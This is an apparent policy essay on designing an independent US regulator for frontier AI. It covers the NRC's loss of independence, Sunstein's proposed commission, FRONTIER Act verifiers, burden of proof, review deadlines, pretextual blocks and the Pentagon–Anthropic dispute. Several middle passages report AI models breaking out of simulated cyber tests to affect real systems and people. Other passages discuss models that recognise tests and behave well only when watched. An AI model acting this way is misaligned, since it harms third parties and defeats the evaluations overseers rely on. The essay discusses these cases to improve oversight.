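The NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year. Its new general counsel came from the Energy Department and joined a steering committee that includes one of the department's advisers. Three serving officials told Camacho that the commission now makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that the adviser had predicted at a meeting that the commission would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactor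 designs that the Energy and Defense departments had approved. Another person familiar with the meeting said the adviser had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

The administration argues that regulation has stifled nuclear power for decades. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the current chair, Ho Nieh, says soaring demand for electricity requires faster decisions and that independence does not mean isolation. Some of the changes may be improvements. A former chair from the Obama years welcomed guidance that lets NRC staff observe the other departments' reviews. But White House control has slowed some work that the industry wanted. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, and it was still under White House review in February 2026.

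In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped its principle of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing standards. In July the NRC proposed removing the principle from its own rules, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent expert committee to novel and safety-significant matters, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). These changes suggest that the department promoting nuclear power now influences the rules for nuclear safety, though they don't prove that American reactors have become less safe.

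An AI commission would face similar pressure, because the Commerce Department both promotes American technology exports and runs CAISI. Removal protection alone would not have prevented most of what happened at the NRC, so the commission would also need to appoint its own general counsel and decide individual cases without White House review. Since Slaughter, a president might be able to override the bar on White House review. Congress could at least require the commission to publish any instruction it receives from another part of the government.

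### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

The law professor Cass Sunstein proposed a new federal regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) in September, less than three months after Slaughter. Sunstein once ran the White House office that now reviews the NRC's rules. He suggests five members and a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives than a single director. The commission would investigate companies, require regular reports, write binding rules and impose fines. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. It could also issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably with judicial review. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

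He sees a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to do so. The main obstacle is that the commission could make binding rules and impose fines, much as the FTC does. Congress could drop these powers to improve the chance of protecting the members from removal, but the commission would then only be able to advise.

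The emergency power also needs tighter wording. The word "or" would let the commission act against a threat that was imminent but minor, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires a risk that is both imminent and catastrophic. Sunstein calls his notes preliminary, and a drafter could easily fix this, but the constitutional problem is much harder to fix.

### Substitutes for removal protection

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
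|---|---|---|
| A president's public pledge to dismiss members only for cause | An expert commission with full powers | Legal force, and any hold on the next president |
| A federal court that decides on blocks | Judges whom the president cannot dismiss | Technical expertise and the ability to start a case |
| Licensed private verifiers | Technical skill and some distance from officials | The power to issue binding orders |
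| A body inside the legislative branch | Distance from the president, and the power to investigate and publish | The power to license or block |

Sunstein himself proposes the pledge. He concedes that nobody could enforce it but thinks it could still matter. The history of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives him some support. No statute expressly protects its members from dismissal, yet Gorsuch notes that they were generally independent in practice until Slaughter. That custom lasted for decades because presidents respected it. But a promise will probably not stop a president who badly wants to dismiss a commissioner. A president could make the promise harder to break by also agreeing to send Congress written reasons 30 days before any dismissal.

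Anthropic's draft bill would use a court, which is the most independent of the four because federal judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. But judges can rule only on cases that someone brings, so the court could do nothing if the Commerce Department ignored a dangerous model. Congress could partly make up for the judges' lack of expertise by assigning the cases to a few judges with technical advisers, much as it did for the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance.

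Private verifiers, such as the evaluators in the FRONTIER Act, do not work for the president, but an official who licenses them may be able to threaten their licences. The companies they examine usually pay them. Congress also cannot avoid the rule on removal simply by calling a regulator private. It set up the board that oversees company auditors as a non-profit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down its members' extra layer of protection from removal.

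The model for a legislative body is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that the office's head cannot exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. The office could therefore examine a blocking order and publish its findings, but not overturn the order. The president nominates the office's head. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists Eric Ueland, a former White House aide, as the nominee in November. Trump has tried to dismiss the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, who works in the Library of Congress. A court order has let her stay while she challenges her removal.

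Combining these arrangements would lose less than using any one alone. A legislative office could investigate and publish its findings even when the agency preferred to do nothing, while a federal court decided on binding orders. American states and other countries have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns only the federal government. Britain's Parliament could fully protect an AI commission's members, though a later Parliament could repeal that protection.

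### Capture by the industry

Commissioners whom a president cannot easily remove can still be influenced by the companies they regulate. William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling, is an awkward example for defenders of independence. According to Gorsuch, he owed his post mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to close connections with lumber companies that the FTC had recently investigated. Economists call a regulator captured when it serves an industry's interests instead of the public's. Removal protection can make capture worse, because an elected government cannot easily replace a commissioner who has grown too close to a company.

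In a more serious case, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Evidence on officials who later take jobs in industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who moved to private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show their skill. The effect may depend on what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC values a lawyer who knows how to win. An AI developer would also value a former commissioner's knowledge, but it has an immediate interest in getting its model approved.

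The risk is unusually high for frontier AI because so few organisations employ people who understand the models. Many suitable commissioners will have worked for a leading laboratory and may own shares in it. A statute could require them to sell those shares, keep them out of cases about former employers for several years, and bar them from working for a frontier developer for two years after they leave. It might also have to provide for their pay during those two years to attract good candidates. Disqualification can also leave the commission without a quorum. If three of five members had worked for the company under review, the other two would be too few to decide its case, so the statute should provide substitutes, perhaps university researchers with no ties to the industry.

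## Evidence, deadlines and what happens when time runs out

Commissioners with no ties to the industry would still depend on tests that other people run. A developer has its model months before anyone else does, and it has the computers to test the model and records of how its staff use it. Government testers and outside evaluators can check part of the developer's work, often in a hurry. A commission reviewing a blocking order would see only the evidence in the file, and might have only days to decide whether that evidence was enough.

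### The developer's own tests

Even a developer that publishes a great deal can miss important facts about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the company's models between February and July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, models now score too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research for the tests to show how much further their abilities go. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers.

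In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Those records contained a fourth case, from January. A much wider search, of 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth case anyway, but it did so because it was preparing material for an outside evaluator.

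A developer also chooses how to describe what it finds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and its chief executive agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A commission should therefore ask for the test records as well as the company's account of them.

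### CAISI and the private verifiers

The US government's tester, CAISI, has a budget of about $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too little to assess models systematically and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on licensed third-party evaluators called independent verification organisations.

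| | CAISI | Verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Why developers take part | They volunteer | The law requires very large developers to hire a verifier |
| Who pays | The government | In practice, the developer under examination |
| Classified material | Easier to obtain | Harder to obtain |
| Who could put pressure on it | The Commerce Secretary | The developer, and the official who grants the licence |
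| What it can do about a dangerous model | Advise the department | Refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours |

Testing is expensive partly because it can do harm, so a small budget has to cover secure facilities as well as skilled staff. Britain's AISI put Claude Mythos 5 through a simulated break-in 43 times, deliberately connecting it to the internet and switching off the usual cyber safeguards. In nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

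Under the US House of Representatives bill, a verifier seeking a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary for AI Security could approve the plan only if every part of it is "adequate to ensure" that models reach an acceptable level of risk. Taken literally, this standard is close to impossible to meet, because no existing test can ensure this. An Under Secretary could use the phrase to reject every applicant. Developers would then never have to hire a verifier, because that duty begins only after the department has licensed one with capacity to take on work.

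Each developer picks its own verifier. Section 5, which creates the verifiers, does not specify who pays them, but Sexton assumes that the laboratories will and warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps. The bill forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but only in the separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The department could extend that ban to verifiers through its conflict-of-interest rules, but a developer could still replace a strict verifier with a lenient one.

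An experiment in India suggests a better way to choose and pay verifiers. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied factories in Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less. Frontier models are harder to measure than smokestacks, and there are too few verifiers and laboratories to assign verifiers as freely. But a commission could still assign them and pay them from a levy on developers.

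A verifier would lose its licence if its plan proved misleading, it stopped following the plan, it lost its independence, or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified proved too risky, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception rewards a verifier for reporting problems, even doubtful ones, which may usefully offset its wish to please the client. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct.

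The 72-hour limit for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk starts only when the verifier itself determines that the risk exists, so a verifier that suspects a danger but keeps asking for more tests does not miss the deadline. The bill could close this gap by also requiring an immediate, confidential notice when a verifier has a serious suspicion.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's, and it compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its first large study under such access, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models,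 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

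The November study shows how much the power to redact can matter. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order not to help competitors. METR was free to say so and to describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers still cannot check the conclusion. The conclusion is also uncertain, because the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed its main measure.

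Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from a body that has to decide whether to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to unredacted assessments. A commission would need the same access, because it could not properly review the department's decision from a redacted copy.

### METR's reviews and tests that a model can recognise

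METR also reviewed the August risk report's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developer did not intend, was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

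According to Anthropic's report, one reason the company might miss such a risk is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass the test and then behave differently with customers.

Dangerous models that detect a test and behave safely during it can change a release decision. Suppose that 2 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the safe ones. A model that passes has a 0.45 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught detect it and behave safely, the test catches only 40 per cent, and the chance after a pass rises to 1.3 per cent. A regulator who blocks models with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous should release a model that passes in the first case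 and block one that passes in the second.

A commission should ask how often a test misses the behaviour it is meant to detect. Testers can estimate this by training a model to conceal a known dangerous behaviour and checking whether their methods find it. The estimate may be too low, because a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

### Secret evidence and the commission's own experts

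The government's classified cyber tests are a problem for the developer as well as for the commission. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give the developer "all information" he relied on, and the hearing provision contains no exception for secrets. If a court read the provision strictly, he would have to show the developer an intelligence report or decide without using it. A court might instead imply an exception, but that exception could grow to cover most of the file.

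Britain's House of Lords held in 2009 that people under terrorism control orders must be told enough of the case against them to instruct the security-cleared lawyers who see the rest. A similar compromise could let a developer learn which kind of attack its model had completed, but not which government system was the target, while the commission would see everything.

The commission's experts would do more good by reading the raw results, spotting weak inferences and asking for the one experiment that might change the answer than by repeating every test. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it noticed that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and that the survey was too small to show much. Such checks are easier if the tests are repeatable. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that repeatability matters alongside access and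 expertise.

### Who has to prove what

METR's May review also shows why the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, matters. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. The model might have stayed off the market if the law had required Anthropic to prove safety from its own report, but the government would have lost if it had had to prove danger.

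There is a serious argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, because they hold most of the evidence and makers of drugs and aircraft have to show that their products are safe. But those industries have mature testing methods, which AI developers lack for misalignment. If a developer had to rule out misalignment with confidence, then on METR's assessment Anthropic could not have released its summer models, and its competitors might have done no better. Such a rule would amount to a moratorium. Some people want one, but a legislature that does should vote for it openly rather than bring it in through a rule of evidence.

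Dividing the burden of proof makes more sense. The developer should have to hand over its evidence and give testers access, and if it refuses, the commission should be free to assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable. The agency should have to prove that the statutory grounds for a block exist, and the standard of proof should rise with the length of the block. Reasonable suspicion should be enough for a week's hold, while a block of several months should require proof that the danger more likely than not meets the statutory test. Weaker evidence may be enough when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because publication is irreversible.

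The FRONTIER Act follows part of this pattern. A preliminary determination comes first, and the Secretary bears the burden at the later hearing. But the bill does not define the "adequate evidence" he must show there, so he could take it to mean any evidence that a reasonable person might accept, even if better evidence pointed the other way.

Statutory thresholds can also block low-risk models. METR examined another part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A statute that required a block at that threshold would have stopped them despite the low risk. A merely plausible crossing is a better reason for more testing than for a block.

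### When the clock starts

A deadline means little unless the law says when the review period begins. If it began on the day a developer announced a release, there would be very little time for review. METR's autumn study covered one question at one company, and it took just over eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. A study of that length would not fit within a 30-day review like the voluntary one in the June executive order.

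In a progress report from June, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release. If evaluators already know a company's systems, they can spend the final weeks on what is new in a particular model. The formal review period could then start when the developer files its test results and gives the testers access to the model. The agency might have five working days to point out anything missing, after which the file would count as complete.

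A deadline does not bind an agency that can extend it at will. American merger law handles this fairly well. Companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government. If the government asks for more information, they must wait until they have supplied it and then normally another 30 days. After that, the government must go to court if it wants to stop the merger. For AI, the agency could have one short extension if it named the unfinished test, and any further extension would need the commission's consent. The clock would stop while a developer withheld access, but not because the agency was short of staff.

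### Release or hold

The default rule determines whether a model may be released if the deadline passes without a decision. The FDA has opposite defaults for drug trials and drug sales. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects. A trial exposes relatively few people, under supervision, and the agency can halt it. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. EU law on services generally treats a permit as granted if the authority misses its deadline, though member states may provide otherwise for an overriding public interest.

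If a model must be held back when an agency misses its deadline, the agency can block it by doing nothing. The agency then gives no reasons, and the developer may have no decision to appeal. If the model can be released when the deadline passes, the developer gains by answering slowly or sending testers more documents than they can review. Officials may also rush to meet the deadline. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than others, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

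If the deadline passes without a decision, release is usually the better default for a hosted model, since the agency can still act afterwards. The law should bar publication of weights until someone decides, but a judge should take over the case after a fixed time limit. Access for selected customers could follow the more lenient rule for hosted models while the weights remain on hold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model without waiting for approval. Once the Secretary has issued a provisional order, his delay also favours release. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary cannot make the order final until he has ruled, and the provisional order lapses by day 45 even if he has not. He cannot issue a second one without materially different facts. This protects customers of a hosted model from official inaction. But if the dispute is about weights, the developer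 could publish them on day 46 because the department had not ruled in time.

### What a day of delay is worth

A simple calculation can help to set the length of a review. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* the chance that more review would find the danger if it exists, *L* the harm, *t* the number of extra days and *D* the cost of each day's delay. More review is worth its cost if

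*q* × *s* × *L* > *t* × *D*.

Suppose the agency wants another 30 days to test Larch, the invented model. It estimates a 5 per cent chance that Larch is dangerous and a 20 per cent chance that the extra testing would find the danger if it exists. Each day of delay costs $5 million, so 30 days would cost $150 million. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the expected benefit of the delay is 0.05 × 0.20 × $1 billion, or $10 million, and the agency should allow the release. If the possible harm is $100 billion, the expected benefit is $1 billion, and the agency should keep testing. The expected benefit equals the cost when the possible harm is $15 billion, far above the $1 billion in damage at which the FRONTIER Act's powers begin.

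Testers usually find the most obvious problems early, but the formula treats the 30 days as a block. If they have a 19 per cent chance of finding the danger within ten days, the last 20 days add only one percentage point. Even with $100 billion at stake, those 20 days have an expected benefit of $50 million and cost $100 million, so the agency should stop after ten.

The formula also assumes that finding the danger prevents the whole harm. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, holding Larch back prevents much less. If Larch is a hosted model, its developer might discover the danger soon after release and withdraw the model, so review beforehand adds less than it would for published weights. The formula also has no term for the chance that more testing produces a false alarm and blocks a safe model. *D* has to include losses to customers and to defenders who need the model to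 repair software. The developer knows most about these losses and has a reason to exaggerate them. Many people would also refuse to weigh deaths against sales in dollars, or would accept larger losses than the formula allows to avoid a small chance of an immense disaster.

Officials can get almost any answer by changing the inputs. If the agency set *s* at 1 per cent instead of 20, even the $100 billion case would favour release. The agency should therefore have to give the commission its estimates in writing, so that the commission can check whether the agency uses the same estimates for a company it likes.

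### Orders that lapse unless a commission confirms them

Some dangers will not wait for a calculation. For these, a statute could adapt the Dutch practice of acting first and sending the decision to a committee within days. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders expire, but no outside body has to confirm them. A statute could combine expiry and confirmation like this:

| Day | Step | What the agency must show | If nobody acts |
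|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency issues the order and sends the file to the commission | Written grounds to suspect a danger on the statutory list | There is no order |
| 7 | The commission confirms, narrows or cancels the order | The same grounds, and a test that could settle the matter by day 30 | The order lapses |
| 30 | The commission decides on a longer block | That the model more likely than not meets the statutory criteria | The order lapses |

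If there is no decision on publishing a model's weights by day 7 or day 30, the case would go to a judge, and publication would stay on hold for up to 14 more days.

A week is too short to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous, so by day 7 the commission would decide only whether the suspicion was reasonable and whether the agency was using the time to test it. An official who wanted only to hurt a developer would struggle to propose a useful experiment. If this system had existed in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to put the evidence about the jailbreak in writing by 19 June. The commission could then have asked CAISI to try the same technique on rival models. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and published it on 30 June.

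Officials may be tempted to let an order lapse and issue it again. Italian governments did this for years with emergency decrees, which expire unless parliament converts them into law within 60 days. The Constitutional Court stopped the practice in 1996. The FRONTIER Act sensibly bans a second provisional order unless the facts are different, and an AI commission should decide whether they are.

### A tester too small for the clock

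None of these deadlines works if the tester cannot meet them. Developers tend to release models close together. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out 17 days apart in June. Suppose a tester can examine one model at a time, takes 30 days over each, and receives two models 17 days apart. The second waits 13 days, so its results arrive 43 days after its developer filed. With a 30-day limit and release by default, the public gets the second model when the tester is only 17 days into examining it. With a hold by default, the tester's backlog delays the developer by 13 days.

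A government could change the outcome of many cases without amending the statute, simply by cutting the tester's budget. If models can be released when the deadline passes without a decision, the cut lets more of them out unexamined. If they must be held, the cut keeps more of them off the market, and ministers could help a favoured company by moving its model to the front of the queue. The commission should therefore control the order of the queue, and it should put planned releases of weights first. It should also be able to hire licensed verifiers when the government's testers fall behind, with developers sharing the cost.

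More money for testing could easily be worth it. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to the $100 million that Sexton proposes would cost another $85 million a year. If each day of delay costs $5 million, as in the example, the increase would pay for itself by saving 17 days of delay a year across the whole industry, before counting the benefit of finding any dangers.

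## How an agency comes to pursue goals outside its mandate

A minister can cut a testing body's budget, or move a favoured company up its queue, without having to give a written reason. The motive behind an order blocking a release is just as hard to see, because an official can cite one reason and act on another.

### Reasons on the list, off the list and hidden

An agency that blocks a model for a reason listed in the statute stays within its mandate, even if it makes an honest mistake because a test was faulty or an official misread it. It goes outside its mandate when it acts for an unlisted reason. It may do so openly, for example by saying that a release would embarrass the country before a summit, or it may hide the reason by citing a listed danger, which lawyers call pretext.

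Officials often have more than one reason for a decision. Suppose the agency blocks the release of Larch, the invented model, which really would help novices attack a power grid, and the minister also resents its developer. The useful test is whether the agency would have made the same decision without the resentment. If it would have, the block is sound even though the minister resents the developer.

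An agency can also interpret a listed term broadly enough to cover a reason outside its mandate. It then states that reason openly and claims that the statute allows it, so the dispute is about what the term means and need not involve anyone's honesty.

### Bureaucratic drift

Legislators often fail to correct an agency that strays from its mandate because doing so usually takes a new statute, which any of several people can block. Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained this in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989).

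Suppose policy is measured on a scale from 0 (release everything) to 10 (block almost everything). The House prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and they agree on a statute at 5. The agency's officials prefer 9. If they enforce the law at 7, the House and Senate want to restore 5, but the president vetoes the bill. If they enforce it at 8, all three politicians would rather have 7, so a correcting statute can pass. The officials can therefore shift policy by two points without being overruled. If all three politicians had wanted 5, they would have overruled any shift.

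McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that legislators do better to bind an agency beforehand. If the agency must announce its plans, hear objections and meet a burden of proof, the groups that won the original bargain can warn legislators before the decision is final. Closed criteria work similarly, since a court can return the policy to 5 on the model's scale of strictness without a new law. The model leaves out a good deal, and its single scale cannot represent an official who is lenient to one company and harsh to another.

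Politicians can also push an agency away from its mandate. Kenneth Shepsle (1992), in *Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency*, distinguished drift by officials from drift by later politicians who no longer want the original bargain. In the example, a new president who prefers 9 could order the agency to enforce the law at 9 and veto any bill to correct it, in which case the civil servants may be the ones defending the statute.

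Close political control of an agency keeps officials from pursuing their own goals, but it also makes them obey a president who dislikes the law. Making the agency independent prevents the president from interfering but gives officials more freedom to depart from the mandate themselves. A closed list of statutory criteria has the advantage of binding both the president and the officials.

### What it would look like in a release decision

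| What the agency is doing | What an outsider would see | An innocent explanation that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a critic | A block soon after the developer attacks the government in public | The developer speaks out often, and the tests happened to end that week |
| Favouring a rival | A hold on one model while a similar one goes on sale | The rival did better on unpublished tests of its safeguards |
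| Bargaining for military or commercial terms | The block ends just after the developer signs a contract or agrees to pay | The contract reduced the danger, perhaps by giving testers access |
| Shaping political content | Questions in a safety review about the model's answers on elections or gender | Testers are checking whether the model could run covert propaganda |
| Slowing a review without refusing | Repeated requests for information and no decision | The agency has too few testers, or the results are hard to interpret |

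Bargaining over approval to release a model has a close precedent in export licensing. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China in return for export licences. The payment did nothing to reduce any threat the chips posed to national security, and if the chips were too weak to pose one, the companies should have received the licences without paying.

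The fourth form can be lawful when the government is buying models for its own use. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. People can object to that standard, but the government announced it as a condition of its own purchases. An unwritten condition on a model's release would affect what every other customer could read.

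Timing alone is weak evidence of motive. Suppose 10 per cent of blocks are retaliation, and 80 per cent of those come within a month of the developer publicly criticising the government. Because large developers criticise governments often, 40 per cent of honest blocks also come within a month of criticism. A block that follows criticism then has an 18 per cent chance of being retaliation (0.08 out of 0.44). Now suppose the agency also cleared a quieter company's model with the same test results, which happens in 70 per cent of retaliatory cases and 10 per cent of honest ones. If the two signs are independent, the chance rises to about 61 per cent. An investigator therefore needs the files on other companies' models, which the blocked developer normally cannot get.

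### The halt at Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site the government would study for permanent storage of spent nuclear fuel. The Energy Department applied to the NRC, the nuclear regulator, for a construction licence in June 2008. By law the NRC had to consider the application and approve or reject it within three years, or four with an extension.

Barack Obama had campaigned against the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, and Nevada's Harry Reid led the Senate. In March 2010 the Energy Department asked to withdraw its license application for the site. It argued that the site was no longer a workable option, not that it was unsafe. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing board refused the request in June because the statute called for a decision. The commissioners took until September 2011 to rule on that refusal, and then split 2–2.

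By then the review had stopped anyway. In October 2010 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who had once worked for Reid, told staff to begin closing it down. He relied on a proposed budget that Congress had not passed. The commission's inspector general later found that Jaczko had the authority to do this but had not been open with all his colleagues about the consequences. Congress had also stopped providing new funds for the review, so from outside the closure looked like the result of a money shortage.

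Aiken County in South Carolina, which has a large store of nuclear waste nearby, sued along with the states of South Carolina and Washington and several other parties. The D.C. Circuit held the case for a year to let Congress clarify the law, but Congress did not. In August 2013, in In re Aiken County, the court ruled 2–1 that the NRC was "simply flouting the law" and ordered it to resume. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the commission still had at least $11.1 million for the review, and that neither a president nor an agency could ignore a statutory duty over a policy disagreement or because Congress had not yet paid for the whole project. Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the remaining money would only pay for unpacking the commission's boxes and packing them up again.

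Garland underestimated what the money could achieve, but he was right about the licence. The staff used the funds to finish their safety report by January 2015 and found that the proposal met most of the requirements, although the Energy Department still lacked some land and water rights. The licensing hearing did not resume, and the NRC appears never to have made the decision the statute required. The commission was formally independent throughout, but this did not protect it from a chairman who shared the president's aim.

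### Emergency contraception and the FDA

In 2001 a group of health organisations asked the FDA to allow sales of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The manufacturer filed its own application in 2003. Outside advisers voted 23–4 in favour and the agency's scientific reviewers agreed, but in May 2004 a senior official rejected the application, citing too little data on girls under 16.

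Missing data is a proper reason to refuse a drug, but the FDA's refusal to allow sales of the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription was unusual. The Government Accountability Office found that FDA advisers considered 23 proposals to end a drug's prescription requirement between 1994 and 2004. The Plan B proposal was the only one the agency refused after the advisers voted in favour. The manufacturer reapplied for older buyers only, and the FDA postponed a decision until August 2006, when it approved non-prescription sales to women aged 18 and over.

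In Tummino v. Torti (2009), Edward Korman, a federal judge in Brooklyn, found that the FDA had delayed its decision on over-the-counter sales of the emergency contraceptive Plan B for political reasons and had not acted in good faith. Staff had testified that their superiors wanted to refuse approval at first, to appease the administration's supporters. The agency tended to act when senators were holding up the confirmation of its commissioner. Korman gave it 30 days to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B without a prescription and ordered it to reconsider its other restrictions on the drug.

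The interference continued after Obama replaced George W. Bush. In December 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius publicly overruled her, which no secretary had done before on a drug approval. Sebelius pointed out that some girls can conceive at about 11 and that the manufacturer's data did not cover them. The FDA answers to the Health Secretary, so she could give the order. In April 2013 Judge Korman nevertheless held that her decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent", and ordered sales without any age limit. The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA approved the one-pill version for everyone.

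The process took more than twelve years, under presidents of both parties. The FDA based both refusals on a type of reason that drug law allows, so a reviewer who read only the refusal letters would have found little to object to. The evidence of pretext came from testimony and from how the FDA had treated other drugs.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute over Claude has produced the fullest record so far of American officials using a national security power against a frontier developer, and two courts have interpreted that record in opposite ways. The dispute concerned military purchasing and did not stop the public from using the model.

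The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, it had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a term allowing "all lawful uses", and on 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

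Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and called it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The paperwork followed the next week. Its only rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, he emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

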